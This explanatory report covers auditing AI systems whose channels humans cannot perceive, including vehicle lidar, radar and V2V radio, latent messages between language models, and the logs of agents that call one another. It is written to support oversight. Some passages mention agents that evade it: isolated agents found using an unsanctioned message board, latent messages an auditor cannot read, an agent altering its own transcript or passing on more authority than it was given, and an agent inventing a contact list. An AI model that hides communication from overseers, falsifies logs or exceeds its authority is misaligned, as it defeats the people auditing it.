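# Overseeing AI that senses or communicates through channels humans cannot access

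## What humans cannot see or hear, and what an audit must establish

Many AI systems act on signals that no person perceives, or exchange messages that no person reads. An automated car steers using laser and radar echoes and radio messages from other cars. AI agents, which are models that pursue a task by calling tools, other software or other agents, exchange requests with servers around the clock. In some experimental systems, one model sends another raw numbers instead of text. Here, a channel means any path by which a system takes in information from the world or exchanges it with another system. In an audit, someone other than the system examines what the system received, sent and did, and why.

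Suppose a car is driving itself at 50 km/h through a dust storm. An oncoming car, hidden in the dust, brakes hard and broadcasts a radio warning. The first car receives it and begins to brake gently, at 4 m/s². About a second later, it has slowed to 36 km/h, and its lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) detects a person in the lane 10 metres ahead. The car brakes fully, at 9 m/s², and stops with more than four metres to spare. Its cameras recorded brown haze, and a passenger would have felt two jolts without seeing a reason for either.

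The case is invented, but its parts exist. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) describes an example, chosen by Waymo, in which a robotaxi's camera picked up almost nothing in a Phoenix dust storm while its lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. The two-stage brake comes from *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025). In that design, a radio message can trigger only the gentle stage. The full stage requires a detection by the car's own sensors, because a mistaken emergency stop is dangerous and standard radio messages between vehicles carry no safety guarantee. The published system uses routine position messages at junctions, and it relies on radar and cameras instead of the dust-storm car's lidar.

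### How the channels work

A lidar sends out a short infrared pulse and times the echo. The distance to the object is *R* = ½*cτ*, where *c* is the speed of light and *τ* is the round-trip time (Guo, 2025, *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*). One nanosecond of delay corresponds to about 15 cm, so the echo from a person 10 metres away returns after about 67 nanoseconds. Repeating the measurement in thousands of directions produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of the points where the laser hit something. Most automotive lidars work at a wavelength near 905 nanometres, which people cannot see because human vision ends at around 700.

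The lidar receiver picks up sunlight as well as echoes, so a circuit records a point only when the signal crosses a threshold. Guo sets the threshold at five times the typical size of the noise, which keeps false triggers below three in ten million comparisons. An echo too weak to cross the threshold leaves no point, so a gap in a point cloud is poor evidence that the road is empty. Echoes weaken with the square of distance, and rain, fog and dust scatter them further (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020, *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*).

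Radar also times echoes, but with radio waves. The common automotive type transmits continuously while sweeping its frequency, and calculates the delay from the difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies. If the frequency rises by 10 megahertz every microsecond, the echo from a stationary object 30 metres away arrives 0.2 microseconds late and 2 megahertz below the signal being sent at that moment. Motion also shifts the frequency (the Doppler effect), so the radar measures speed directly. Some sensors on such a car work within the range of human perception, such as the microphones that Waymo (2026) uses to pick up sirens.

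A V2V (vehicle-to-vehicle) broadcast is a short radio message that any equipped vehicle in range can receive. The routine type, which American engineers call a basic safety message and Europeans call a cooperative awareness message, reports the sender's position, speed and heading. Crash avoidance requires ten of these messages a second, according to NHTSA (2024), the US road-safety regulator. In its earlier proposal to make the radios compulsory, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), NHTSA put the range at 300 metres or more and stressed that radio works around corners and through other vehicles.

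Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*, count more than two million cars sold in Europe with the radio that carries the routine messages. A newer kind of message lists what the sender's sensors have detected, including pedestrians who carry no radio. The paper allows just 13 bytes per object for type, position and other basic data. To avoid overloading the radio channel, senders leave some objects out. An early 2026 draft revision of the European standard gives priority to objects with a high "value of information", so a pedestrian stepping into the road outranks a parked car. An auditor who finds no pedestrian in such a message therefore cannot conclude that the sender failed to detect one.

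An API (application programming interface) call is a request from one program to another. An agent booking a trip sends the airline's server a few lines of structured text containing the name of an operation, the dates and airports, and a key that identifies the caller. The server replies in the same form. Agents often call other agents this way. Anyone with a little training can read a single call.

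A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. The numbers at each stage are called activations, or hidden states. Ordinarily the model uses the final list to choose one next token, and only that token leaves the model. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) skipped that step and passed the last layer's hidden states directly to a second model, which is called sending a latent message. They cite an estimate by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that a token carries about 15 bits and a hidden state about 40,000.

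### Four obstacles

These channels are opaque for different reasons, and the remedy for one does little for another.

Humans cannot sense lidar signals directly, but software can draw the returns stored by the car as a picture, in which a person can usually make out a pedestrian. This solves most of the problem. However, the picture only shows where the laser hit, not how the driving software interpreted the points.

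A latent message poses a different problem because an auditor can record it perfectly and still be unable to read it. Plotting its numbers does not help, since they do not represent a scene that a viewer would recognise. The auditor has to translate the message with interpretive tools, or change it and observe what the receiving model does differently.

V2V traffic decodes into labelled fields, so any one message is easy to follow, but there are too many, arriving too fast, for a person to keep up. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) simulates a motorway with 60 vehicles per kilometre. If all of them had radios, a car receiving everything sent within 300 metres would get about 360 routine messages a second from about 36 vehicles. The same simulation gives an unassisted driver 2.5 seconds to react, and about 900 messages would arrive in that time.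 According to slides by Waymo, a car's own sensors produce hundreds of millions of readings a second, and the car makes driving decisions at least ten times a second. The remedy is to have software check every message as it arrives, and to replay slowly the few seconds that turn out to matter. People often call the logs of busy agents unreadable, but they belong in this group too because the difficulty is only their size.

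Finally, the overseer may not know that the channel exists. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated agents had been using an unsanctioned message board. Better displays and decoders don't help until somebody finds the channel. Finding it means listing every antenna, network connection and shared file that a system can reach, then looking for behaviour that those channels cannot explain.

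The obstacles can also combine. Auditors would have to find a latent message sent over an undeclared link, then record it, before they could try to interpret it.

### From the world to the brake

A chain of steps connects the person in the road to the pressure on the brakes: world, sensor, perception, message, decision, action. 4brad's *How does a robocar see a pedestrian*, written about the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, divides the chain more finely into sensing, preliminary classification, tracking, path prediction, planning and commands to the controls. Within perception, Li and Ibanez-Guzman distinguish an object's physical description (its position, speed and shape) from its category and from a prediction of what it will do next. For the dust-storm car, these might be a narrow upright cluster 10 metres ahead, the label "pedestrian", and a forecast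 that the pedestrian will stay in the lane.

The radio warning comes from a second chain, in which the oncoming car sensed something, interpreted it, braked and composed a message. Another manufacturer may have built the hardware that did this, and another company may hold its logs. The two chains meet inside the first car, shortly before it decides to brake.

An error can occur at any link, and from the outside it can look like an error at a different link. An audit therefore has to answer five questions.

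1. What did the system receive? For the dust storm this means the lidar returns and the radio message as they arrived, each with its time. Without times nobody can tell whether the warning came before the gentle braking or after it.
2. Was it true? A working radio can faithfully deliver a wrong position, and dust can reflect laser light. The answer has to come from outside the channel in question, for instance from the other car's log or a different sensor. NHTSA pointed out in its 2017 proposal that V2V data can serve to validate a return from an on-board sensor. The comparison works in the other direction too.
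3. What did the system make of it? The points may be in the right place and the label wrong, or the label right and the predicted path wrong.
4. What influenced the action? A car can detect a pedestrian correctly and brake for some other reason.
5. Is the record complete? Suppose the recorder in the dust-storm car had stored lidar and braking but no radio. The file would look whole, with a pedestrian detected and a car that stopped. The only oddity would be that the braking began a second before the detection, with nothing in the log to cause it.

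Completeness is the hardest thing to establish from the record alone, and the usual records were not designed for that purpose. The recorders that regulators require in automated vehicles mainly log what the driving system did and when it was in control. For software agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists three kinds of material that investigators need: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. Developers and the companies that deploy agents may hold some of this material where nobody else can see it, so an outside auditor may not know what to ask for.

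### Recording, explanation and intervention

Auditors can look for the answers in three ways. They can record what passes through a channel, obtain an explanation of why the system did what it did, or intervene by changing one thing and observing whether the outcome changes.

Even a complete, precisely timed recording of a system's messages can omit the reasons for them. *Know What, Know Why* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the brief warnings roadside radio units now broadcast don't include why the unit issued them, and proposes adding that information.

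An explanation can agree with every recorded fact and still mislead. "The car stopped because its lidar detected a pedestrian" is true of the dust-storm car, but the car also needed the radio warning to stop within the 10 metres available. Stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed and *a* is deceleration. Under full braking from 36 km/h, that comes to 5.6 metres. Without the warning, the car would have reached the same spot at 50 km/h and needed 10.7 metres. If the lidar had missed the pedestrian, gentle braking alone would have taken 12.5 metres. In either case the car would have hit the person, and reaction delays would have added to the distance. An explanation that mentions only the lidar would lead an auditor to overlook the radio.

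A matched control can expose this. It is a rerun identical to the original except that one message or input is missing or replaced. Zimmermann and colleagues did something close to it on a large scale, simulating 925 real German junction crashes with three different cars. A car with one radar and one camera avoided 36.4 per cent of the crashes, a car braking gently on radio messages alone avoided 74.4 per cent, and a car with both avoided 88.3 per cent. The simulation assumed that every vehicle had a radio and that no message was lost. Much of the radio's advantage also came from being allowed to brake up to 2 seconds before the predicted impact. Under the 1.25-second limit that applied to the sensor-triggered brake, radio alone avoided 41.0 per cent.

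The comparison was possible because the design keeps a separate brake stage that only the sensors can trigger. Zimmermann and colleagues note that an earlier junction-braking system merged radio and sensor data before deciding, which made it impossible to tell the sources apart. The gentle braking stage in their own design also uses merged data, so an auditor cannot tell from a logged deceleration of 4 m/s² which channel caused it. An auditor of such a system would have to rerun the decision with one input withheld, which is possible only if someone saved the inputs before they were merged.

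An auditor can test whether a message affects the receiving model without decoding the message. Du and colleagues tested their latent messages on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. On familiar kinds of task, the receiving model succeeded 70.48 per cent of the time with the message and 62.14 per cent without it. With a message from a different task, the rate was 61.43 per cent, so the mere presence of a message did not produce the gain. The pattern held on unfamiliar tasks, but the gap was narrower, with rates of 65.42, 62.19 and 61.94 per cent respectively. The results would be much the same if the sender had added an instruction unrelated to the chore.

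## Choosing what an automated vehicle records

Rerunning a car's decision requires saved inputs, but an automated vehicle produces too much data to keep it all. Its designers must choose which data to keep, what event triggers permanent storage, how many seconds to store, where to put the record and who may read it. Regulators have already made some of these choices in rules for two kinds of recorder.

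The event data recorder (EDR) is the crash recorder in ordinary cars. It typically stores data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a summary of advice that the research company TRL gave the UK transport department. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not trigger recording, because it slows the car very little. By conservation of momentum, if a two-tonne car travelling at 36 km/h hits an 80-kilogram person and the two move on together, the car slows by only about 1.4 km/h.

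The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) is a recorder for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. It logs time-stamped events and records a more detailed time series around a trigger such as a collision. The logged events include the ADS being switched on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and falling back to a safer state when something goes wrong, according to the *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

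In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts that require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD): UN Regulation No. 185, which is legally still a draft, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Each has an annex on the DSSAD. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025) shows that the annexes grew out of guidance the forum had endorsed a year earlier.

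### Which data to keep

A car can save data from any stage between its sensors and its brakes. The table uses the dust-storm car from the previous section as an example.

| Data | What an investigator can establish with it | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data and received messages | Whether the lidar picked up the pedestrian, and whether the radio warning arrived first | Evidence of objects that the software missed, and the chance to rerun perception |
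| Detected objects | What the software took the pedestrian to be, and where | The means to tell a perception error from a planning error |
| Planned path | What the ADS intended to do next | The means to tell a bad plan from a good plan badly carried out |
| Commands and vehicle motion | How hard the ADS told the brakes to work, and how the car responded | The means to tell a software fault from a brake fault |

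Much of the value of recorded data comes from comparing different kinds of it. Chen and Hynd's project built a framework for finding inconsistencies between what an automated driving system (ADS) planned to do, what it did and what its manufacturer had claimed about its safety. That comparison needs at least two kinds of data from the same moment. The project sorted possible data elements into "must haves" and "nice to haves", because each one adds to the manufacturer's recording burden.

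The storage needed depends heavily on which data the vehicle records. If a lidar produces 2.6 million points a second and each point takes up 16 bytes (four for each of three coordinates and four for brightness), it generates 41.6 megabytes a second, or about 582 megabytes in 14 seconds. If the software tracks 100 objects, describes each in 64 bytes and updates the list ten times a second, 14 seconds of the object list take up 0.9 megabytes, about 650 times less.

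Radio messages also take up little storage. In the previous section's motorway simulation, a car received about 360 V2V messages a second. At an assumed 300 bytes each, 14 seconds of them would fill 1.5 megabytes. Saving storage may justify discarding lidar points, but it is a poor reason to discard the messages.

The object list is small because it leaves out everything that the software did not recognise as an object. If the person in the dust returns 40 lidar points and the software classifies them as dust, the list has no entry for the person. An empty road would leave the same record, so no analysis of the list can tell the two situations apart. The raw points do differ, because they include the cluster only when the person is there.

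Even raw lidar data contains no points for echoes below the receiver's threshold. An investigator would need data from a different sensor or another vehicle's log to find a person the lidar missed.

Raw data also allows replay, in which an investigator runs the recorded inputs through the same software version to reproduce its decision. With only an object list, the investigator can rerun the planning software but has to take the perception software's output as given.

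The UN annexes partly make up for the weakness of object lists by requiring images. An April 2026 correction to the draft regulation made visual images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The GTR received the same correction. An image can show a pedestrian the software never detected, and anyone can look at it. But images are least useful in darkness, fog and dust, where a car depends most on its other sensors.

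The time series in the annexes also covers vehicle dynamics and "sensor information", which could mean anything from a fault code to a full point cloud. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the working group on recorders approved definitions for detected objects. The published summaries do not mention raw lidar or radar returns, received V2V messages or the planned path. The table of data elements in Annex 8 of the regulation, or Annex 6 of the GTR, determines whether a manufacturer must keep any of these. An auditor should check that table and, until then, assume that raw data and messages exist only in the manufacturer's own logs, if at all.

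### What triggers a recording

A recorder can keep the seconds before a crash only by recording all the time. It writes into a loop of memory, where new data replaces the oldest. When a trigger fires, the recorder copies the loop into permanent storage. Otherwise, the data disappears within seconds.

The car in the dust storm stopped without hitting anyone, so an ordinary EDR would have stored nothing. A DSSAD would show that the ADS was in control and might log an emergency manoeuvre. But if time-series data is saved only when there is a collision or a fallback, nobody could later tell whether the radio warning or the lidar started the braking.

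Regulators have not decided how to handle near misses like this one. The working group left them to a second phase of work. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of notes from the group's March 2026 meeting, members need to clarify the concept and how it contributes to safety.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, according to a list of working papers on GlobalAutoRegs. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. The dust-storm car's lidar detected the pedestrian 10 metres away, with the car closing at 10 metres a second, so the time to collision was one second. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the car would have saved its data from the episode. The industry associations OICA, for manufacturers, and CLEPA, for suppliers, submitted a position paper on the idea.

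Such a trigger would capture many near misses, but it has the same weakness as the object list. If the software misses the pedestrian, it has no distance to divide and the trigger never fires. A trigger based on impact or deceleration does not need the software to detect an object.

OICA and CLEPA object to deceleration triggers for other reasons. In their paper on lorries and buses, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), they call sudden deceleration, the vehicle's last stop and the activation of safety systems unreliable signs of a crash. They also consider sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger for a system that must store time series over several months. They prefer a detected collision, combined with either an optional airbag-system trigger or a new independent one.

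The strength of this objection depends on what the recorder keeps. Suppose a vehicle brakes hard ten times a day for 180 days, producing 1,800 recordings. These would fill about a terabyte with the lidar assumed earlier, but only 1.6 gigabytes with object lists alone. A manufacturer could therefore save object lists and radio messages at every hard stop and reserve raw data for collisions.

The complaint about unreliability also rests on the assumption that the recorder exists to document crashes. An auditor studying how an ADS behaves has good reason to collect hard stops that did not end in a crash. OICA and CLEPA have proposed automatic emergency braking as a trigger for ordinary EDRs, so the industry does not reject every trigger short of a crash.

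Even a broad set of triggers fails to capture some events. If the software overlooks a pedestrian and the car narrowly misses them, there is no braking or impact to trigger a saved recording, and the loop overwrites the evidence before anyone can complain.

### How much time to cover

In *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), the engineering standards body SAE International recommended keeping 5 seconds of data from before an event, the same as for event data recorders (EDRs). The recording period after a crash is much shorter, up to 250 milliseconds for impact and rollover sensors, because the crash may destroy sensors or communication links. SAE International argues that no facts support the idea that a longer record before the event would change a crash analysis.

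A case that the UK transport department brought to the working group in May 2026 suggests that a record of a few seconds can be too short. In a collision investigated by the US accident investigator NTSB, the car gave the driver three stages of alerts, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The first alert lasted 5 seconds and the second lasted 8, and then a final alert told the driver to put their hands on the wheel. A record of only the last 5 or 7 seconds would omit the first alert, so an investigator could not tell from it how much warning the driver had received. SAE International wrote its recommendation when, by its own account, automated driving systems were not yet in commercial use.

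OICA and CLEPA now propose much longer periods for driver warnings in ordinary EDRs: 600 seconds before a collision for drowsiness warnings and 240 seconds for distraction warnings. A warning takes up only a few bytes, so ten minutes of warnings need almost no storage, while ten minutes of the lidar data assumed earlier would take up 25 gigabytes. Using one recording length for all data therefore makes little sense. The DSSAD's list of time-stamped events already provides a longer history of who was in control, without a trigger.

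The period after a collision matters because the ADS still has duties then. Under the draft GTR, the vehicle should remain stationary unless a road safety agent directs it otherwise. A record that ends after 250 milliseconds cannot show whether the vehicle stayed where it was. Seven seconds of images can show a vehicle setting off again immediately, but not one that sets off after half a minute.

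The sampling rate determines how precisely an investigator can order events within the chosen period. For the next version of the ordinary EDR, regulators wanted ten samples a second instead of two to help with accident reconstruction. Manufacturers objected to the burden, but the working group sided with the regulators. The dust-storm car braked gently for about a second. At two samples a second, the record would contain about two readings of that braking, which could have started anywhere in a half-second gap. At ten samples a second, the gap would be a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

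### Where to store the data and who may read it

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer may store DSSAD data in the vehicle or elsewhere if people can retrieve it through an interface that follows a public standard. Chen and Hynd compare the DSSAD to an aircraft's black box, but in February 2026 the working group had not decided whether its storage should resist fire. Data sent elsewhere survives a fire only if the transfer finishes in time. Over a mobile connection of 20 megabits a second, the 582 megabytes of lidar data would take almost four minutes to send, while the object list would take less than half a second. A manufacturer that relies on remote storage should therefore send the small records first.

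People who have the recorded data may still not understand it. The draft GTR requires standard output formats and information from the manufacturer on how to interpret them, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This requirement matters most for object lists, where readers cannot interpret a field such as "confidence 0.6" until the manufacturer explains what the software does at that value.

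Who can access the data is more contested. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, told NHTSA that the GTR gives "authorized entities" access without defining them or stating what legal process they must follow. The Alliance also objected to making location data available through the vehicle's entertainment screen. The guidance is at least partly narrower on screen access. It requires the vehicle to display data on when the ADS was switched on and off, but restricts access to the timestamps to protect personal data.

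The Alliance also worries about litigation. The draft GTR states that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision". American courts give parties to a lawsuit broad rights to demand documents, so a claimant could use DSSAD data and internal safety analyses as evidence that a manufacturer broke this absolute rule. The Alliance wants the law to prevent claimants from using internal analyses as admissions.

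Regulators reply that the recorder has a different purpose. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that liability was not the main goal of the DSSAD requirements, though others could use the data for it. In practice the purposes overlap. Chen and Hynd point out that a DSSAD record can confirm that the ADS was driving, in which case the company responsible for the ADS, rather than the person on board, would be liable in Great Britain. Manufacturers are right to expect lawyers to ask for the data. That justifies clear rules on access but is a weak reason to record less, because a missing record harms manufacturers whose systems worked properly as well as victims with sound claims.

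### Where the rules apply

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. If adopted, it enters into force the same day, except for countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported at the time of the June vote that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which does not match the formal notice for the regulation.

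The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. Vehicles approved under older rules may carry a different recorder. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has its own DSSAD requirements. In January 2026 Sweden asked whether the UN planned to align them with the new ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. China told the same meeting that its national regulation would build on the GTR draft with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An auditor needs to know which rules applied to a vehicle before deciding that its record is incomplete.

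GTR No. 26 belongs to a separate 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and it is not directly binding. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin incorporating some or all of the regulation into national law, and must explain why in writing if it decides it cannot.

The United States has no equivalent rule. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and as of March 2026, Sidley found no federal regulation specifically for ADSs. The firm thought the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. The Alliance urged the US government to vote for the GTR but opposed any American version that conflicts with self-certification. Manufacturers must report certain incidents to NHTSA under its standing orders. The regulator learns from such a report that something happened, but an auditor who wants the lidar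 points or radio messages behind it has to get them from the manufacturer.

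## Recording what software agents send one another

Software agents have no standard recorder like the ones in cars. Their messages are easier to store than lidar data because they are small and mostly text. But a single task can pass through agents run by several companies, and each company's log covers only its own part. An auditor has to combine those logs and decide which to trust when they conflict.

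*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault.

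### What the protocols carry

In late 2026, agents mainly use two protocols, or agreed formats for messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, such as a database or a reservation system. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another. The MCP project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released a new version in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A.

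The flight booking would involve four kinds of exchange:

1. Discovery: the user's agent downloads the agency's "agent card", a file at a fixed web address that lists what the agency's agent can do and how to reach it. In MCP, an agent asks a server for a list of its tools and the inputs each one expects.
2. Task handover: the user's agent sends an A2A message describing the flight. The agency's agent usually opens a task with its own identifier, then reports whether the task is in progress, needs more input or has finished.
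3. Tool call: the airline's agent sends the reservation system an MCP request containing the name of a tool and its arguments, such as the date and fare class.
4. Result: the reservation system replies with text or structured data. The agents pass the ticket back along the chain as an "artifact", A2A's name for what a task produced.

An auditor can read most of the traffic between software agents directly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes API calls as the most legible way for an agent to act. But some fields are harder to use.

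| Field | What an auditor can read | What else to save |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name, arguments and text results | Everything | The tool's description at the time, since servers can change it |
| Images, audio and raw bytes | Nothing until software decodes them | The file type and the original bytes |
| Handles, such as a shopping-basket number | Only the label | The basket's contents, which stay on the server |
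| Links to files or web pages | Only the address | A copy, since the content may change |
| Request state, a string that the client returns to the server unchanged | Often nothing, since only the server needs to understand it | The server's own record of what the string meant |

The raw bytes in an A2A message could even carry a latent message, which no ordinary decoder would make readable.

Some information never enters the traffic, because the A2A specification lets agents cooperate without sharing their plans, memory or tools. An optional extension described in Google's *A2A Extensions* partly fills this gap by adding a nested record of the tools and other agents that an agent called. But the agent's own side produces that record, so an auditor still needs other evidence to check it against.

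A2A's task identifiers also don't cover every exchange. Ghumare points out that an agent may answer a simple request with a single message and never open a task. An auditor who searches only by task identifier would miss those messages.

### The logging procedure

The procedure starts with identifying each agent. MCP messages usually include the names of the client and server, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), each side reports its own name and the protocol does not verify it. A log should instead record the credential that an agent used to prove its identity. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, recommend giving every running copy of an agent a separate identity tied to a named owner. If ten copies share one account, the log can show that one of them bought the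 ticket, but not which one or on whose behalf.

Next, each task needs a correlation identifier, a label that appears in every log that records part of the task. MCP's request numbers cannot do this because a sender can reuse a number once the earlier request has been answered. MCP reserves a separate field for two identifiers, a trace identifier that stays the same throughout the task and one for the step that made the call. With these, an auditor can assemble a trace, the linked record of everything that belongs to one task.

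The field is optional, so an auditor should run a test task and check that the identifier reaches every log. Ordinary software should copy the identifier from message to message, because a language model might omit or alter it. The July version of MCP also removed session identifiers (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so logging tools that grouped calls by session need another way to group them.

The log must also show who authorised what, and when. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose one kind of record for each handover of authority and another for each change in permissions, such as when a user lets an agent edit a calendar it could previously only read. From these records, an auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any time. Software can also check that no agent passed on more authority than it had. If the user authorised €200 and the airline's agent received a limit of €900, an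 agent exceeded its authority, even if every message was otherwise valid.

Finally, three parties should keep separate logs:

- The agent's operator logs the instructions, context and messages the agent handled. This is the fullest record, but the operator controls it, and an agent with write access to its own transcript could alter it.
- A gateway, a program through which network traffic passes, logs what crossed the network. MCP now puts the tool's name in a header that gateways can read without opening the rest of the message. Servers reject requests whose header and body disagree, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). A gateway misses calls to programs on the agent's own machine.
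- The system called logs what it was asked to do and what it did. Kühlewind and Birkholz want this record to reflect the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it.

Even these logs can miss influence that passes through shared files. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which several agents organised an event together. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file named after the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days looking for it. No message passed the false belief from the file to the agents that found it, so a log of messages alone would not have explained their behaviour. The operator also needed to record who created each file and on what evidence.

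Whether anyone can require such records depends on who runs the agents. A company that runs every agent can impose one log format. Companies that share a platform have to agree on one, and on the open internet nobody has the authority to require one.

### One booking through three agents

Suppose the user asked for an economy ticket costing up to €200 and received a business-class ticket for €840. An auditor collects the logs, selects the entries with the booking's trace identifier and sorts them by step.

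| Step | Log | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | User's agent | 10:00:04 | Sent to agency: economy, up to €200 |
| A | Agency's agent | 10:00:05 | Received from user's agent: economy, up to €200 |
| B (follows A) | Agency's agent | 10:00:09 | Sent to airline: economy, up to €200 |
| B (follows A) | Airline's agent | 10:00:07 | Received from agency: any class, up to €900 |
| C (follows B) | Airline's agent | 10:00:11 | Called reservation system: business, €840 |
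| C (follows B) | Reservation system | 10:00:11 | Booked: business, €840 |

The airline's agent appears to have received the message two seconds before the agency sent it, probably because the companies' clocks differ. Sorting by time alone would put these two entries in the wrong order, so each entry needs to include a reference to the step it follows from.

Every step should appear in two logs with the same content. The entries for steps A and C match, but those for step B do not. Either the agency's or the airline's entry is false, or something changed the message on the way. The user's agent is probably not at fault, because the agency itself logged receiving the right limit from it.

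To settle the matter, the auditor needs evidence that neither company could have made up. A gateway run by a third party might hold a copy of the message. If the agency's agent signed its messages with a private cryptographic key, the airline could produce the signed original, which it could not have forged without that key.

Comparing the two sides' records can also reveal a missing entry. Suppose the reservation system recorded two bookings but the airline's agent logged only one call. The agent's log may be incomplete, or someone else may have used its credentials. The second booking may also come from an innocent retry. Under the July version of MCP, a client that loses its connection while waiting for a result must send the request again with a new number, even though the system may already have completed the first booking. A retry is likely if the two calls were identical and a few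 seconds apart, but not if the bookings were for different passengers.

This comparison fails if both parties omit the same exchange. The auditor would then need a record from outside both companies, such as the user's card statement.

Matching logs do not always show who was at fault either. Suppose the user asked for something "cheap and flexible", the agency interpreted "flexible" as "refundable", and the only refundable seat left was in business class. The logs would all match, and each step would look reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that responsibility can only be assigned to the agents as a group. They recommend deciding in advance which people will answer for the outcome.

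### Detecting later changes to a log

After the user complains, the agency might be tempted to edit its log, but a hash chain can expose the edit. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the record changes the fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint.

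A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds 3 times the amount in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits as the new fingerprint. The chain starts from 0. Suppose the agency's agent truthfully logged that it sent a limit of €900, and someone later changed that entry to €200.

| Entry in the agency's log | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Received limit: €200 | 7 × 0 + 3 × 200 = 600, giving 600 | 600 |
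| Sent limit: €900, later changed to €200 | 7 × 600 + 3 × 900 = 6,900, giving 900 | 7 × 600 + 3 × 200 = 4,800, giving 800 |
| Ticket price: €840 | 7 × 900 + 3 × 840 = 8,820, giving 820 | 7 × 800 + 3 × 840 = 8,120, giving 120 |

If the agency deposited the final fingerprint, 820, with an outside body on the day of the booking, the auditor can recalculate the chain and compare the results. The altered log gives 120, so someone must have changed it after the deposit. Without a deposit the chain offers little protection, because whoever edited the entry could also recalculate the fingerprints that follow. Even with deposits, a company that makes one a day can rewrite that day's entries until it does so.

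The toy rule is easy to cheat. A forger who also changed the ticket price to €740 would get 7 × 800 + 3 × 740 = 7,820, which restores the fingerprint 820. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make such a substitute practically impossible to find.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it. If the agency's agent had sent €900 but logged €200 from the start, the agency would have deposited 120, and the auditor would recalculate 120 and find nothing wrong. Only a comparison with the airline's log, or with a copy of the message itself, would reveal the false entry.

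### The draft standard

Kühlewind and Birkholz combine these methods in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The proposal uses a shared identifier to link records of actions, conversations with users, handovers of authority and changes in permissions. Users, agents and outside services each record their own part, so the auditor does not have to trust the agent.

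The proposal adds two forms of assurance. Attestation provides evidence of which software made a record and how it was configured at the time. A transparency log is an append-only public or shared register that confirms a record existed at a certain time, like the outside deposit in the hash-chain example. Together, they make it harder to replace the logging software with a version that falsifies records, or to rewrite its output later. The draft acknowledges that they do not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators in every role colluding.

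The proposal is an individual draft, not an IETF standard, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Its second version, dated 7 September 2026, expires on 11 March 2027 unless it is updated. The field names are placeholders, and the draft lists detailed specifications that still need to be written. A supplier can claim to follow the draft's design, but an auditor should not accept a claim that the supplier complies with an IETF audit standard.

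### Privacy and cost

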